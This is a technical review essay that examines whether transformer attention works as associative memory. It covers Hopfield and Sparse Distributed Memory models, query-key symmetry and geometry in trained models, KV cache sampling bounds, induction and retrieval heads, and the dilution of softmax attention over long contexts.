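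Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, derived attention from a different model of memory, Pentti Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory (1988). In Kanerva's model, each pattern has an address (a string of n bits) and a pointer (the content to return). The memory has many neurons, each with a fixed random address. Writing a pattern adds its pointer to every neuron within d bits of the pattern's address, and reading averages the contents of every neuron within d bits of the query. Each pattern therefore counts once for every neuron within d bits of both its address and the query.

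With 64-bit addresses and d = 5, about 8.3 million possible addresses qualify if the query equals the pattern's address. The count falls to 1.3 million if they differ in 2 bits, 231,000 for 4 bits and 36,000 for 6 bits. Each 2-bit step divides the count by between 5 and 7, so the decline is roughly exponential. The count then falls faster and is zero beyond 10 bits. Dividing each pattern's count by the total over all patterns gives something close to softmax, at least for the nearby patterns that carry nearly all the weight.

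The approximation requires queries and keys of norm 1 and a suitable β. Bricken and Pehlevan checked β in transformers trained for five translation tasks. These transformers used Query-Key Normalization, which rescales queries and keys to norm 1 and learns β. The learned values were between 10 and 25. At β = 10, a key identical to the query gets about 22,000 times the weight of a key at right angles to it, so attention in these heads could be far more selective than the standard scaling allows for norm-1 vectors.

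The learned β values are among those that correspond to the best radii for storing many patterns, separating signal from noise, and tolerating noisy queries. This is weak support because the three radii (5, 11 and 15 bits) cover a wide range, and Bricken and Pehlevan derived them for random patterns, while trained keys are not random. For GPT-2, they had to infer β from the size of the dot products, and they describe that comparison as more approximate.

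Unlike both older models, attention also stores patterns that come from the current text and change with every new input. Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that the feed-forward layers hold the long-term memories instead.

### Returning something other than the key

A head that puts all its weight on one position returns that position's value, which may look nothing like the key it matched. *Universal Hopfield Networks* (2022) answers this objection by distinguishing two kinds of memory. An autoassociative memory returns the pattern it matched, as when a blurred photograph of a face brings back the clear one. A heteroassociative memory returns something else stored with the pattern, such as the person's name. Both follow the rule

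z = P σ(Mq)

where M holds the patterns to match, P holds what to return, and σ turns scores into weights. Setting P = M gives the Hopfield update, and a separate P gives attention. Sparse Distributed Memory makes the same allowance, since the pointer stored at one address can be a different address. Bricken and Pehlevan's example is the alphabet, with "a" pointing to "b" and "b" to "c".

The answer supports the word "memory" but gives up the energy function. Ramsauer and colleagues prove convergence for a state that is compared with stored patterns and then updated to a blend of those same patterns. Attention returns a blend of values, which need not lie near the keys, and feeding that blend back in as a query need not lower any energy. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) points to the Energy Transformer, which was specifically designed so that the whole block performs gradient descent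 on a single energy function.

### One step or many

A Hopfield network recalls a pattern by updating its state repeatedly until it settles, whereas an attention layer computes only one update. Ramsauer and colleagues reply that one update is usually enough, because for a well-separated pattern it brings the state within an exponentially small distance of the fixed point. The example behaves this way at β = 10. At β = 0.5, one update leaves the state at (0.24, 0.36), and further updates move it considerably closer to (0, 0.38).

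Sargolzaei (2026) argues in *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* that more steps would do harm. The update depends on the query only through its dot products with the patterns. If the example's query had a third coordinate of 5 and every pattern had a third coordinate of 0, the result would be the same, and the 5 would be lost after one step. Further steps merge different queries. At β = 10, both (0.8, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.3) end at the fixed point next to A.

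Such merging is the purpose of a memory that cleans up damaged patterns, but a language model needs much of the information that merging erases. When Sargolzaei iterated trained attention until it converged, retrieval accuracy fell to near chance, while the output of a single step kept useful information about the query. An ordinary transformer also protects this information by adding the head's output to the residual stream, which still holds the vector that produced the query.

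Evidence also suggests that the first step is the useful one even when the aim is to clean up a noisy input. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) treats a single attention step as the denoising operation. For linear attention, which has no softmax, one step brings the query into the space spanned by the stored patterns, and repeated steps shrink the query towards zero.

*Attention over noisy examples* (2026) stores noisy examples of hidden archetypes in a network with the exponential energy and queries it with a fresh example. One update step, which averages the stored examples, gave a result close to the archetype. Its accuracy did not fall as the number of stored patterns grew, unlike that of a classical Hopfield network. Repeating the update until it converged recovered the archetype only when the dataset entropy, which rises with the noise in the examples, was below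 about 0.06. Above that threshold, the network usually settled on one of the stored examples. Because averaging the examples recovers the archetype better here than retrieving one of them, an attention head may do better by behaving less like a Hopfield memory and more like a kernel smoother.

Another possible reply is that a transformer's layers are the steps. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) start from a network with two groups of units. The feature units x hold the current vector, and the memory units h hold one score per stored pattern. They call h the hidden state, which is unrelated to a transformer's hidden states. Over time, h moves towards the current match scores, and x moves towards the average of the values weighted by softmax(h).

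If the memory units respond instantly, h always equals the current scores, and a time step of the right length reproduces standard attention. If they respond gradually, each layer n computes its weights from a running average of scores:

h_n = α h_{n−1} + (1 − α) q_n K_nᵀ

Standard attention is therefore a limiting case in which the memory units carry nothing over from one layer to the next. Masumura and Taki trained models with α = 0.5, using the same α to rescale the skip connection around attention. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 22.87 to 20.70 for the small GPT-2 architecture and from 20.85 to 19.61 for the medium one. With a LLaMA architecture it fell less, from 14.49 to 14.29.

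These gains are evidence that sharing scores between layers helps, but an unmodified transformer is not a Hopfield network unrolled in time, because each layer has its own projections and hence its own stored patterns. The state therefore has no fixed energy function to descend. Masumura and Taki also use separate matrices for matching and output, which they acknowledge breaks the assumption behind the proof that the energy decreases.

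### Exact retrieval

Softmax gives every pattern some weight, so the final state at β = 10 misses A by a small amount, and any finite β leaves a gap. The classical network can return a stored pattern exactly because its units take the sign of their input, but its capacity grows only in proportion to its size. Santos, Niculae and colleagues combine exact retrieval with exponential capacity. Their energies have the form

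E(q) = −Ω*(Xq) + Ψ(q)

where X now has the patterns as rows. The function Ω, through its convex conjugate Ω*, determines how scores become weights. Ψ determines what happens to the average afterwards, such as layer normalisation. Choosing negative Shannon entropy for Ω and half the squared length for Ψ gives the network of Ramsauer and colleagues. Choosing ½Σ_j p_j² for Ω replaces softmax with sparsemax.

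Sparsemax retrieves the top pattern exactly, giving it all of the weight, once its score leads the next by at least 1. In the example, A leads B by 0.4 before multiplication by β, so any β of 2.5 or more returns A exactly in one step and makes A a fixed point. Softmax at β = 2.5 gives A only 72% of the weight. At β = 0.5, sparsemax still blends A and B in a ratio of 60 to 40, so it too needs well-separated scores to retrieve a single pattern. The framework also covers rules that retrieve a set of k patterns together. These results apply to redesigned layers, whereas a standard transformer uses softmax and retrieves patterns only approximately.

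### Recalling a whole distribution

The theories so far treat each memory as a single vector. In *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, Kawata and Suzuki (2026) treat a memory as the distribution of tokens in a whole document. Each token vector has two parts, one that identifies the document (by its topic, for example) and one for the token's own content. The context mixes tokens from I documents, and the query contains the part that identifies one of them. The task is to predict a number that depends only on that document, such as a sentiment score.

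The theory assumes that topic vectors have norm 1 and that the dot product of any two is zero or negative. If a head scores tokens by β times the dot product of topic vectors, tokens from the right document score β and all others score at most 0. With equal numbers of tokens per document, the right document receives at least

e^β / (e^β + I − 1)

of the weight. For 100 documents and β = 10 this is 99.6%. The head then averages over all the tokens in that document, so it looks up one document and smooths within it.

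Kawata and Suzuki proved that a two-layer transformer followed by a feed-forward network can learn this task from n examples, even if the documents are infinitely long. The expected squared error is at most about exp(−C(log n)^(α/(α+1))), where C is a constant and α is larger for smoother token distributions. This bound falls faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n. They also proved a lower bound with the same exponent of log n, so no method can improve that exponent.

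The theorem allows no more documents than the topic vector has dimensions, a far tighter limit than the exponential capacity reported by Ramsauer and colleagues. It also describes the model that best fits the training examples, but doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. In real text, documents often share topics and tokens have no topic labels, so earlier layers would have to construct well-separated topic vectors before a head could recall anything this way.

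## Do queries and keys in trained models measure similarity?

To test whether a trained head matches similar tokens, we can first split its score matrix W_QK into a symmetric part, which gives two tokens the same score in both directions, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign when the tokens swap roles.

### Likeness, opposition and one-way relations

Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and a skew-symmetric part N:

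W_QK = S + N, with S = ½(W_QK + W_QKᵀ) and N = ½(W_QK − W_QKᵀ)

Swapping the two tokens leaves x_iᵀ S x_j unchanged and reverses the sign of x_iᵀ N x_j. The skew part N therefore adds nothing to a token's score with itself.

The symmetric part has real eigenvalues λ_m and perpendicular eigenvectors e_m of length 1, and it contributes

x_iᵀ S x_j = Σ_m λ_m (e_m · x_i)(e_m · x_j)

A positive eigenvalue raises the score when the two hidden states have components with the same sign along e_m, and a negative eigenvalue raises it when the signs are opposite. If N is zero and no eigenvalue is negative, the score is the dot product of the two hidden states after the same projection is applied to both, which is close to the everyday meaning of similarity.

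Suppose again that the hidden states of "dog" and "barked" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that a head's score matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). The verb then attends to its subject, but the subject does not attend to the verb:

| Pair | Score | From S | From N |
|---|---|---|---|
| "barked" attending to "dog" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "dog" attending to "barked" | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| either word attending to itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

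In a left-to-right model, the mask already stops "dog" from attending to a later verb, but this matrix also doesn't raise a noun's attention score for an earlier verb.

Here S has the eigenvalues 1 and −1, and their contributions cancel when a word is compared with itself. S therefore scores the two different words at 1 and identical words at 0, so even a symmetric score need not be higher for similar words. Mehta (2025), in *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection*, builds a simplified form of attention with the same property from a table of how often words occur together. In that table, "river" and "bank" score 4 with each other, and each scores 0 with itself. Mehta presents separate queries and keys as the extension that allows one-way relations, but reports no measurements of trained models.

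### Symmetry in trained models

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured the symmetry of W_QK in dozens of pretrained models. Their symmetry score compares the sizes of the two parts:

s = (‖S‖² − ‖N‖²) / ‖W_QK‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and −1 for a skew-symmetric one. In the example both parts have size 2, so the score is 0. A large random matrix also scores about 0, so a score of 0 can mean either a clean one-way relation or no structure at all. Saponati and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor of 2, which conflicts with the range of −1 to 1 that they give for it. If their reported values include the factor, we should halve them, but comparisons between models stay the same.

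Their second measure, the directionality score, looks for unusually large rows and columns. Row m of W_QK sets how strongly coordinate m of the attending token affects the score, and column m does the same for the token it attends to. If r is the total length of the rows that exceed the average by a set number of standard deviations, and c is the same total for columns, then

d = (r − c) / (r + c)

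A score of −1 means that only columns stand out, so a few coordinates of the attended token have far more influence than the rest. The name is slightly misleading. The subject-verb matrix is as one-way as a matrix can be, but it scores 0 because it has one large row and one large column.

Saponati and colleagues explain both patterns by how training changes the matrix. If we ignore softmax, each use of token j to predict token i adds a multiple β_ij of x_i x_jᵀ to W_QK. Models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. "Dog" then helps to predict "barked" and "barked" helps to predict "dog", so the pair adds

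β_ij x_i x_jᵀ + β_ji x_j x_iᵀ

This is symmetric if the two terms have equal coefficients. With coefficients of 1 and 0.8, the symmetry score is 0.98. In next-token training, "dog" helps predict "barked", but "barked" doesn't help predict "dog", so only one of the two terms occurs and the symmetry score is 0.

The argument assumes that the two coefficients have the same sign and a similar size. It also treats x_i as the hidden state of the word being predicted, although a real model does not receive that word as input when predicting it. Saponati and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the updates are symmetric, because bidirectional training usually hides only 15% to 30% of the tokens.

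Their explanation for large columns is weaker. In next-token training, a token at position k of N serves as context for N − k later tokens, while only k − 1 tokens help to predict it. Words that tend to come early are therefore context more often than they are targets, and Saponati and colleagues argue that this makes columns grow more than rows. But the squared lengths of the rows add up to the same total as those of the columns, so columns can stand out only by being more uneven. The proof concludes that the row lengths vary more, which points the other way. The case for large columns therefore rests on the measurements, of which the table gives a selection (medians across layers):

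| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | bidirectional | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| ALBERT-base | bidirectional | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| ModernBERT-base | bidirectional | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | next token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Image models trained to fill in hidden patches fit the pattern too, with symmetry scores between 0.26 and 0.40 for the BEiT family. Symmetry separates the two kinds of training fairly well, although ModernBERT-base scores barely higher than Llama 2 13B. The architecture may also matter. Llama 2 7B, where every head has its own keys, scores 0.12, while Llama 3 8B, where four heads share each set of keys, scores 0.00.

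Directionality separates them less well. BERT-tiny, a bidirectional model, has the most negative score, −0.79, and Llama 3 8B appears twice in the results, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

Both scores describe the sum of the score matrices of all heads in a layer, which no single head uses. If one head sends attention from verbs to subjects and another from subjects to verbs, their matrices add up to a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0). This sum has a symmetry score of 1, even though each head is one-way. BERT's symmetry may therefore come from heads that complement each other. The symmetry score also cannot distinguish similarity from opposition, since a matrix with −1 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is perfectly symmetric but gives opposite vectors high scores.

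Similarity seems to be a good starting point for training. Saponati and colleagues trained BERT-style models in which W_K initially equalled W_Q. This makes W_QK symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so every head initially scores similarity. On Wikipedia text, a four-layer model needed 73% fewer passes through the data to match the final error of a model with standard initialization. With 12 layers, the reduction was 20% on Wikipedia and 35% on a large web collection, but there was none on a small set of online comments. The matrices became less symmetric during training but stayed more symmetric than those with standard initialization. Saponati and colleagues relate their results to work by Trockman and Kolter (2023), who improved image classifiers by initializing W_QK near the identity matrix, which scores two hidden states by their dot product.

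### How close queries come to keys

W_QK relates hidden states, but the retrieval claim is often about the query and key vectors themselves. If that claim were literally true, a query would point in nearly the same direction as the key it selects. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, measured the angles between queries and keys in three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They took one head at a time and compared the last 256 queries of an 8,192-token text with 7,935 earlier keys. They left out the first key, an attention sink that receives large weight whatever the token is.

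The remaining cosines were small, and no query came close to aligning with a key. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Keys in these models have 128 components. For comparison, the cosine of two random vectors with that many components has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

Chen and colleagues also averaged the queries and the keys and compared the two means:

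| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.72 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

In Llama and Ministral, queries and keys tend to point in opposite directions on average, while in Qwen3 their means are nearly orthogonal. Qwen3 is also a capable language model, so attention evidently does not require queries and keys to be strongly opposed.

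Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing*, found the same geometry while trying to speed up attention with vector search. In one Llama 3 head, the queries and keys formed two separate clouds on opposite sides of the origin, and their dot products were almost always negative. This causes problems for a standard search method that groups the keys into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the query. Some of the 1,024 clusters received up to 10% of all queries, about a hundred times an even share.

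One solution was to train a small classifier to predict which clusters of keys a query would attend to. In Llama 3.1 8B, this typically cut the fraction of stored keys and values the model had to read by a factor of 20. The relevant keys can thus be predicted from the query, but searching for the nearest keys is a poor way to find them.

### Matching relative to the other keys

A defender of the retrieval claim can reply that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax weights. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights as the running example's 2, 1 and 0. The key with the highest score therefore gets the most weight, however far it is from the query.

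The same fact tells us how to interpret the opposing means. If q̄ is the mean query and k̄ the mean key, we can write the score before scaling as

q·k_j = q·k̄ + q̄·(k_j − k̄) + (q − q̄)·(k_j − k̄)

The first term, which includes the entire dot product between the two means, is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. The second term favours certain keys regardless of which query is attending. Only the third matches particular queries to particular keys, and an ordinary cosine mixes it with the other two. The cancellation requires the shift to apply to every key. If all the ordinary keys score low and the attention sink does not, attention weight shifts from them to the sink.

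Small differences in angle can also have large effects because the vectors are long. Chen and colleagues give typical lengths of 15 to 20 for both queries and keys. For vectors with 128 components, the score is then 20 to 35 times the cosine of the angle between query and key. If two keys have the same length but one has a cosine 0.1 higher, that key gets 7 to 34 times the weight of the other.

Attention can look up keys almost perfectly even when queries and keys have small cosines and their means point in opposing directions, as a construction in one of Chen and colleagues' proofs shows. Each key combines a direction of its own, a direction shared by all keys, and some padding to reach the right length. Its matching query has the same individual direction but points the opposite way along the shared one. We can choose the proportions so that a query has a cosine of 0.1 with its own key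 and −0.2 with every other. With vectors of length 20, its own key gets about 40,000 times the weight of any other, or more than 99% of the total if there are 100 others. The mean query and mean key have a cosine of about −0.29.

Trained heads often concentrate their attention on a small share of the keys. After excluding the first token and the 2,047 most recent ones, Mazaré and colleagues found that 256 of 100,000 keys carried most of the attention weight in most heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Heads in the first layer spread their weight more evenly.

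### How many keys a model needs to keep

The range of cosines also limits how far a model can shrink its memory. To generate text, a model stores the key and value of every earlier token, and dropping some tokens saves space. Chen and colleagues ask how many tokens the model must keep if it selects them before the query is available. They require the output for any given query to be within an error ε of the true output with probability at least 2/3.

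The answer depends on the largest possible score, which is R² = r_k r_q / √d for keys of length at most r_k and queries of length at most r_q, each with d components. With no limit on the cosines, the worst case requires about exp(R²) tokens. For R² = 20 this is about 500 million, far more than the texts contain, so the bound has no practical use.

Now suppose all cosines lie between a and b, with a negative and b positive. The exponential of each score then lies between exp(aR²) and exp(bR²). For n keys the sum of the exponentials is at least n·exp(aR²), so no key can get more than

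exp((b − a)R²) / n

of the weight. Because no single key can dominate, a random sample represents the whole well. Chen and colleagues prove that it is enough to draw

96·exp((b − a)R²) / ε²

tokens uniformly at random, however long the text is.

A hard case shows that no other selection rule can do much better. It uses the construction described earlier, with several copies of each key. Each query gives nearly all its weight to its own group of copies, and each group has a different value. A model that has dropped a whole group cannot answer that group's query, so a model must keep tokens from at least two thirds of the groups on average. The number of groups can be nearly as large as exp((b − a)R²), so uniform sampling is close to optimal in the worst case.

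The result holds if b − a is at most (1 + b)/2. For a wider range of cosines, it is better to sample each key in proportion to the largest weight any permitted query could give it, which lowers the number of tokens to about exp((1 + b)R²/2).

A random sample of keys can be enough even when attention is not a diffuse average. The hard case consists entirely of sharp lookups, and uniform sampling succeeds there because each group has many copies. Chen and colleagues describe uniform sampling as far from the best policy in practice, although it competes with some earlier methods that choose tokens without knowing the query. They leave open whether stored keys in real models have further structure that would make them easier to compress.

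The bound is also less useful at realistic values than its form suggests. Chen and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens grows as about exp(0.6R²) for most of the settings they measured. For R² = 20, that is about 160,000 tokens before multiplying by 96/ε². Their test texts had between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens, so in most cases the guarantee allows no saving. The 0.6 also implies that the highest cosines reach at least about 0.2 and that the range is at least about 0.6 wide. These cosines are small compared with 1, but the vectors are long enough that attention can still be quite selective.

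### Which features produce a score

A cosine compresses everything about a query and a key into one number. We can learn more by dividing the score among the features of the two tokens, which is possible because the score is linear in each hidden state. If x_i is a sum of feature vectors f with strengths a_f, and x_j is a sum of feature vectors g with strengths b_g, then

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (fᵀ W_QK g)

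Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. If "barked" consists of the features "verb" and "past tense", and "dog" of "noun" and "animal", the score has four terms. In a head that links verbs to their subjects, we might expect the verb-noun term to be large and the others small. The sum is exact, but how well it explains the score depends on the list of features, because anything the list leaves out goes into an unexplained remainder.

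*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) applies this idea to queries and keys. The method computes a contrastive covariance for a chosen feature to find which directions carry that feature in the query and key spaces, and how many there are. The paper shows mathematically that the method recovers the correct directions in an artificial setting, then tests the recovered directions by intervening on them in attention heads trained for the experiments.

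The paper then studies two kinds of feature in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. One is semantic category, in heads that pick out items of a particular kind. The other is binding, which links things that belong together in a text. For both, the method finds interpretable features that span only a few directions. It can then measure how much each feature adds to an attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained.

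A query and key can match on a few directions and still have a small cosine overall. Suppose a category accounts for 5% of the squared length of both. A perfect match on the category adds only 0.05 to their cosine, but at the typical lengths this multiplies the weight by 2.7 to 5.9. A head can therefore favour tokens of the right category even if the query and key have nothing else in common.

This suggests a testable meaning of "similarity". A head matches by similarity in some respect if its weights rise when the attending and attended tokens share a value of a specific feature, such as a category. Researchers can test this by changing the feature in one of the tokens and checking whether the attention weight moves as predicted. The subject-verb head would fail such a test because it pairs a verb with a noun rather than another verb. Vaswani and colleagues used the word "compatibility",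 which covers both kinds of head.

If we instead call two tokens similar whenever a head gives them a high score, every head matches by similarity, even one that pairs opposites. No measurement could then contradict the retrieval claim.

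## When do attention heads look up one item, and when do they average many?

Induction heads perform the clearest lookups that researchers have found in language models. After "A B … A", an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in small models and found that it takes two layers.

Suppose a text mentions Li Mu and, a page later, reaches the word "Li" again. In an earlier layer, a head at "Mu" attends to the previous position and adds to the residual stream at "Mu" the information that "Li" came before. In a later layer, the induction head's key projection reads this information, so the key at "Mu" matches the query from the second "Li". The induction head then gives "Mu" most of its weight, and the value from that position raises the probability that "Mu" comes next. One layer is not enough, because the hidden state at "Mu"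 would contain nothing about "Li" for the key projection to read.

"Mu" gets the weight because of the token that preceded it, not because it resembles the second "Li". The earlier token most like the second "Li" is the first "Li", which gets little weight.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the usual test for induction heads. The prompt is a list of 1,000 common tokens followed by the same list again. A head's induction score is the average attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. On this prompt, the best induction heads come close to a dictionary lookup. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.87 and 0.98 for the best head in each of eight small open models, against about 0.01 for a random head.

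Within an ordinary text, words such as "the" and "New" often have several different successors, as *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. If four earlier positions match equally well, each gets at most a quarter of the weight, and the head outputs an average of the four successors.

### Evidence that models use these heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed models through training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

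Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key also included part of the previous token's key, which supplies information that normally takes an extra layer to get. With this change, one-layer models gained an in-context learning ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. This is evidence that the circuit's formation causes the ability, whereas removing a head from a trained model can show only that the trained model depends on it.

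Removal experiments on later models give mixed results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse after the removal but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

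In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing only the best induction head clearly reduced copying in three small models but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did at least as much damage. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. In all three models tested, removing function-vector heads hurt performance on such prompts more than removing induction heads did. In two of the models, induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a long text.

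### Retrieval heads and hybrid models

Induction heads continue repeated text, but answering a question may require finding a passage that shares few words with the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that retrieve such passages. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long irrelevant text and asked a question about it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes their retrieval score, which measures how often a head copies from the needle while the model writes its answer. A head counts as copying when its largest attention weight falls on the needle token that the model is generating.

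Only a small share of heads scored highly. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) recounts that masking these heads sharply reduced factual accuracy on long texts, while masking other heads did not. The score depends on which token receives the largest attention weight, not on how large that weight is, so a head can qualify as a retrieval head while spreading most of its weight over other tokens.

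Hybrid models allow a more drastic test because they mix attention layers with recurrent ones. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every token it can still attend to. A recurrent layer, such as a state-space layer, updates a fixed-size state with each token, so it has to compress the text before any question arrives. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention heads from Jamba-Mini-1.6 and from the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of RecurrentGemma. They hid a sentence about Dolores Park in a collection of essays, using prompts of up to 4,096 tokens.

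With all attention removed, retrieval accuracy was 0% in all three models. Giving the models the text and question twice, a technique intended to help recurrent layers, didn't restore it. But these recurrent layers had trained alongside attention, so the result doesn't show that recurrent layers in general can't learn retrieval.

Michalak and Abreu also kept only the heads with the lowest attention entropy, meaning those with the most concentrated weights. They report that about 15% of heads (5 of 32 per layer in Jamba) were enough for near-perfect retrieval and preserved 84% of performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In their detailed results, however, Jamba's retrieval accuracy began to fall once fewer than 27 heads per layer remained.

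The MMLU figures also conflict. Jamba lost about six points with five heads per layer and 42 points with none. Its original score must therefore have been at least 42, so losing six points would preserve at least 86% of it. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, Jamba lost 9.1 points with five heads per layer and 6.6 with none. A few well-chosen heads can therefore do much of the retrieval, but keeping only the most concentrated heads can be worse than keeping none.

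An experiment on the smaller RecurrentGemma shows how precise the lookup has to be. Michalak and Abreu changed the attention weights while the model generated its answer:

| Weights during generation | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 50.3% |
| zero everywhere except on the needle | 85.7% |
| zero on the needle only | 3.7% |
| needle only, with equal weight on each of its tokens | 3.7% |

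Averaging over the needle with equal weights hurt the model as much as hiding the needle. At the start of the answer, the original weights had a large peak on the needle token the model had to produce next, and equal weights removed that peak. Michalak and Abreu caution that they did not study this manipulation thoroughly, but the result suggests that copying a sentence requires a separate lookup for each token.

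### Three ways to find a word

A model may also use several kinds of match at once. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how models retrieve one member of a pair, as in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier studies, which mostly used two or three pairs, had found that models use the position of the right pair to retrieve the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 groups of words.

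Their method swaps information between two runs of a model. One text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieves its answer, the experimenters replace the last token's residual stream in the Tim run with the one from the Ann run. The new answer depends on what the copied vector contains:

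| Mechanism | What the vector specifies | Answer in the Tim run |
|---|---|---|
| positional | the second pair | jam |
| lexical | the partner of "Ann" | ale |
| reflexive | the token "pie" itself | pie |

Models need the reflexive mechanism because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", so no key at that position can match the question "Who loves tea?" The model first has to identify the earlier token it needs, then use a pointer to that token to retrieve it.

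Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector held a pointer or the finished answer by making the answer in the second text "cod", a word that did not occur in the first. Copying the vector did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did, because the model had retrieved the word by then.

In a list of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the start and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the positional signal as a bell curve over the groups and each of the other two signals as a single spike. This mixture matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A single spike at the right position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from assigning equal probabilities.

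The same retrieval can therefore combine two precise lookups with an imprecise estimate of position. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. But the curves describe output scores after an intervention, not the weights of any one head. When filler sentences separated the groups, the lexical signal weakened. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

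### Keywords as cues

Cues in the text may also help a model recall passages it memorised during training. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, starting from theories of human memory in which cues retrieve stored content.

The first experiment swapped keys and values between pairs of prompts with different answers. Swapping only the values made models give the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Swapping only the keys reduced correct answers to about 30% to 40%, and swapping both produced the other prompt's answer every time. These results fit the view that keys act as addresses and values as contents, but the attention formula already guarantees much of this, because a head's output is made only from values.

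Their second experiment is more informative. They took passages from well-known books that the models could continue word for word, and set the keys of words such as "Alice" and "dormouse" to zero in a few heads. In most models this damaged recall more than doing the same to random words. The two Llama 2 models showed almost no difference. The difference was extreme in Olmo 2, but there the intervention covered every head.

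Setting a keyword's key to zero does not stop words from attending to it, although Dinh and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. A zero key gives a score of 0, while a mask gives minus infinity. Mazaré and colleagues found a Llama 3 head whose scores were nearly all negative, and in such a head a zero key would attract weight. Dinh and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of heads was largely arbitrary. The experiment shows that the keys of certain words matter for recall, but it does not show that the models retrieve by attending to those words.

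### How a lookup turns into an average

The blog post *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* compares an attention head to a program following a pointer, with softmax picking the best-matching key and the head returning that key's value. Softmax comes closer to picking a single key when the best match outscores the others by a wider margin and when there are fewer other keys.

Suppose one key scores s + m and the other n − 1 keys all score s. The weight on the matching key is

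a = exp(s + m) / (exp(s + m) + (n − 1) exp(s))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s + m) gives

a = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−m))

Each additional key adds the same small amount to the denominator, so any fixed lead m eventually becomes too small. The matching key gets half the weight when m = ln(n − 1). This is consistent with the rule in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

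| Number of keys | Weight on the match with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

An attention head can look up one item when there are 1,000 keys but mostly average the others when there are 100,000, even if the top key's score leads the rest by the same amount. This effect is called the dispersion, or dilution, of softmax attention.

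Real scores vary, which lowers the matching key's weight because the exponential favours the highest of the competing scores. If the other scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the sum of their exponentials is about e², or 7.4, times as large as it would be if they all equalled their average. A lead of 10 over that average then works like a lead of 8, and the weight among 1,000 keys falls from 0.96 to about 0.75. Repeated matches raise the combined weight. If 100 of 100,000 keys match, each with a lead of 10 over equal competing scores, together they get 96% of the weight.

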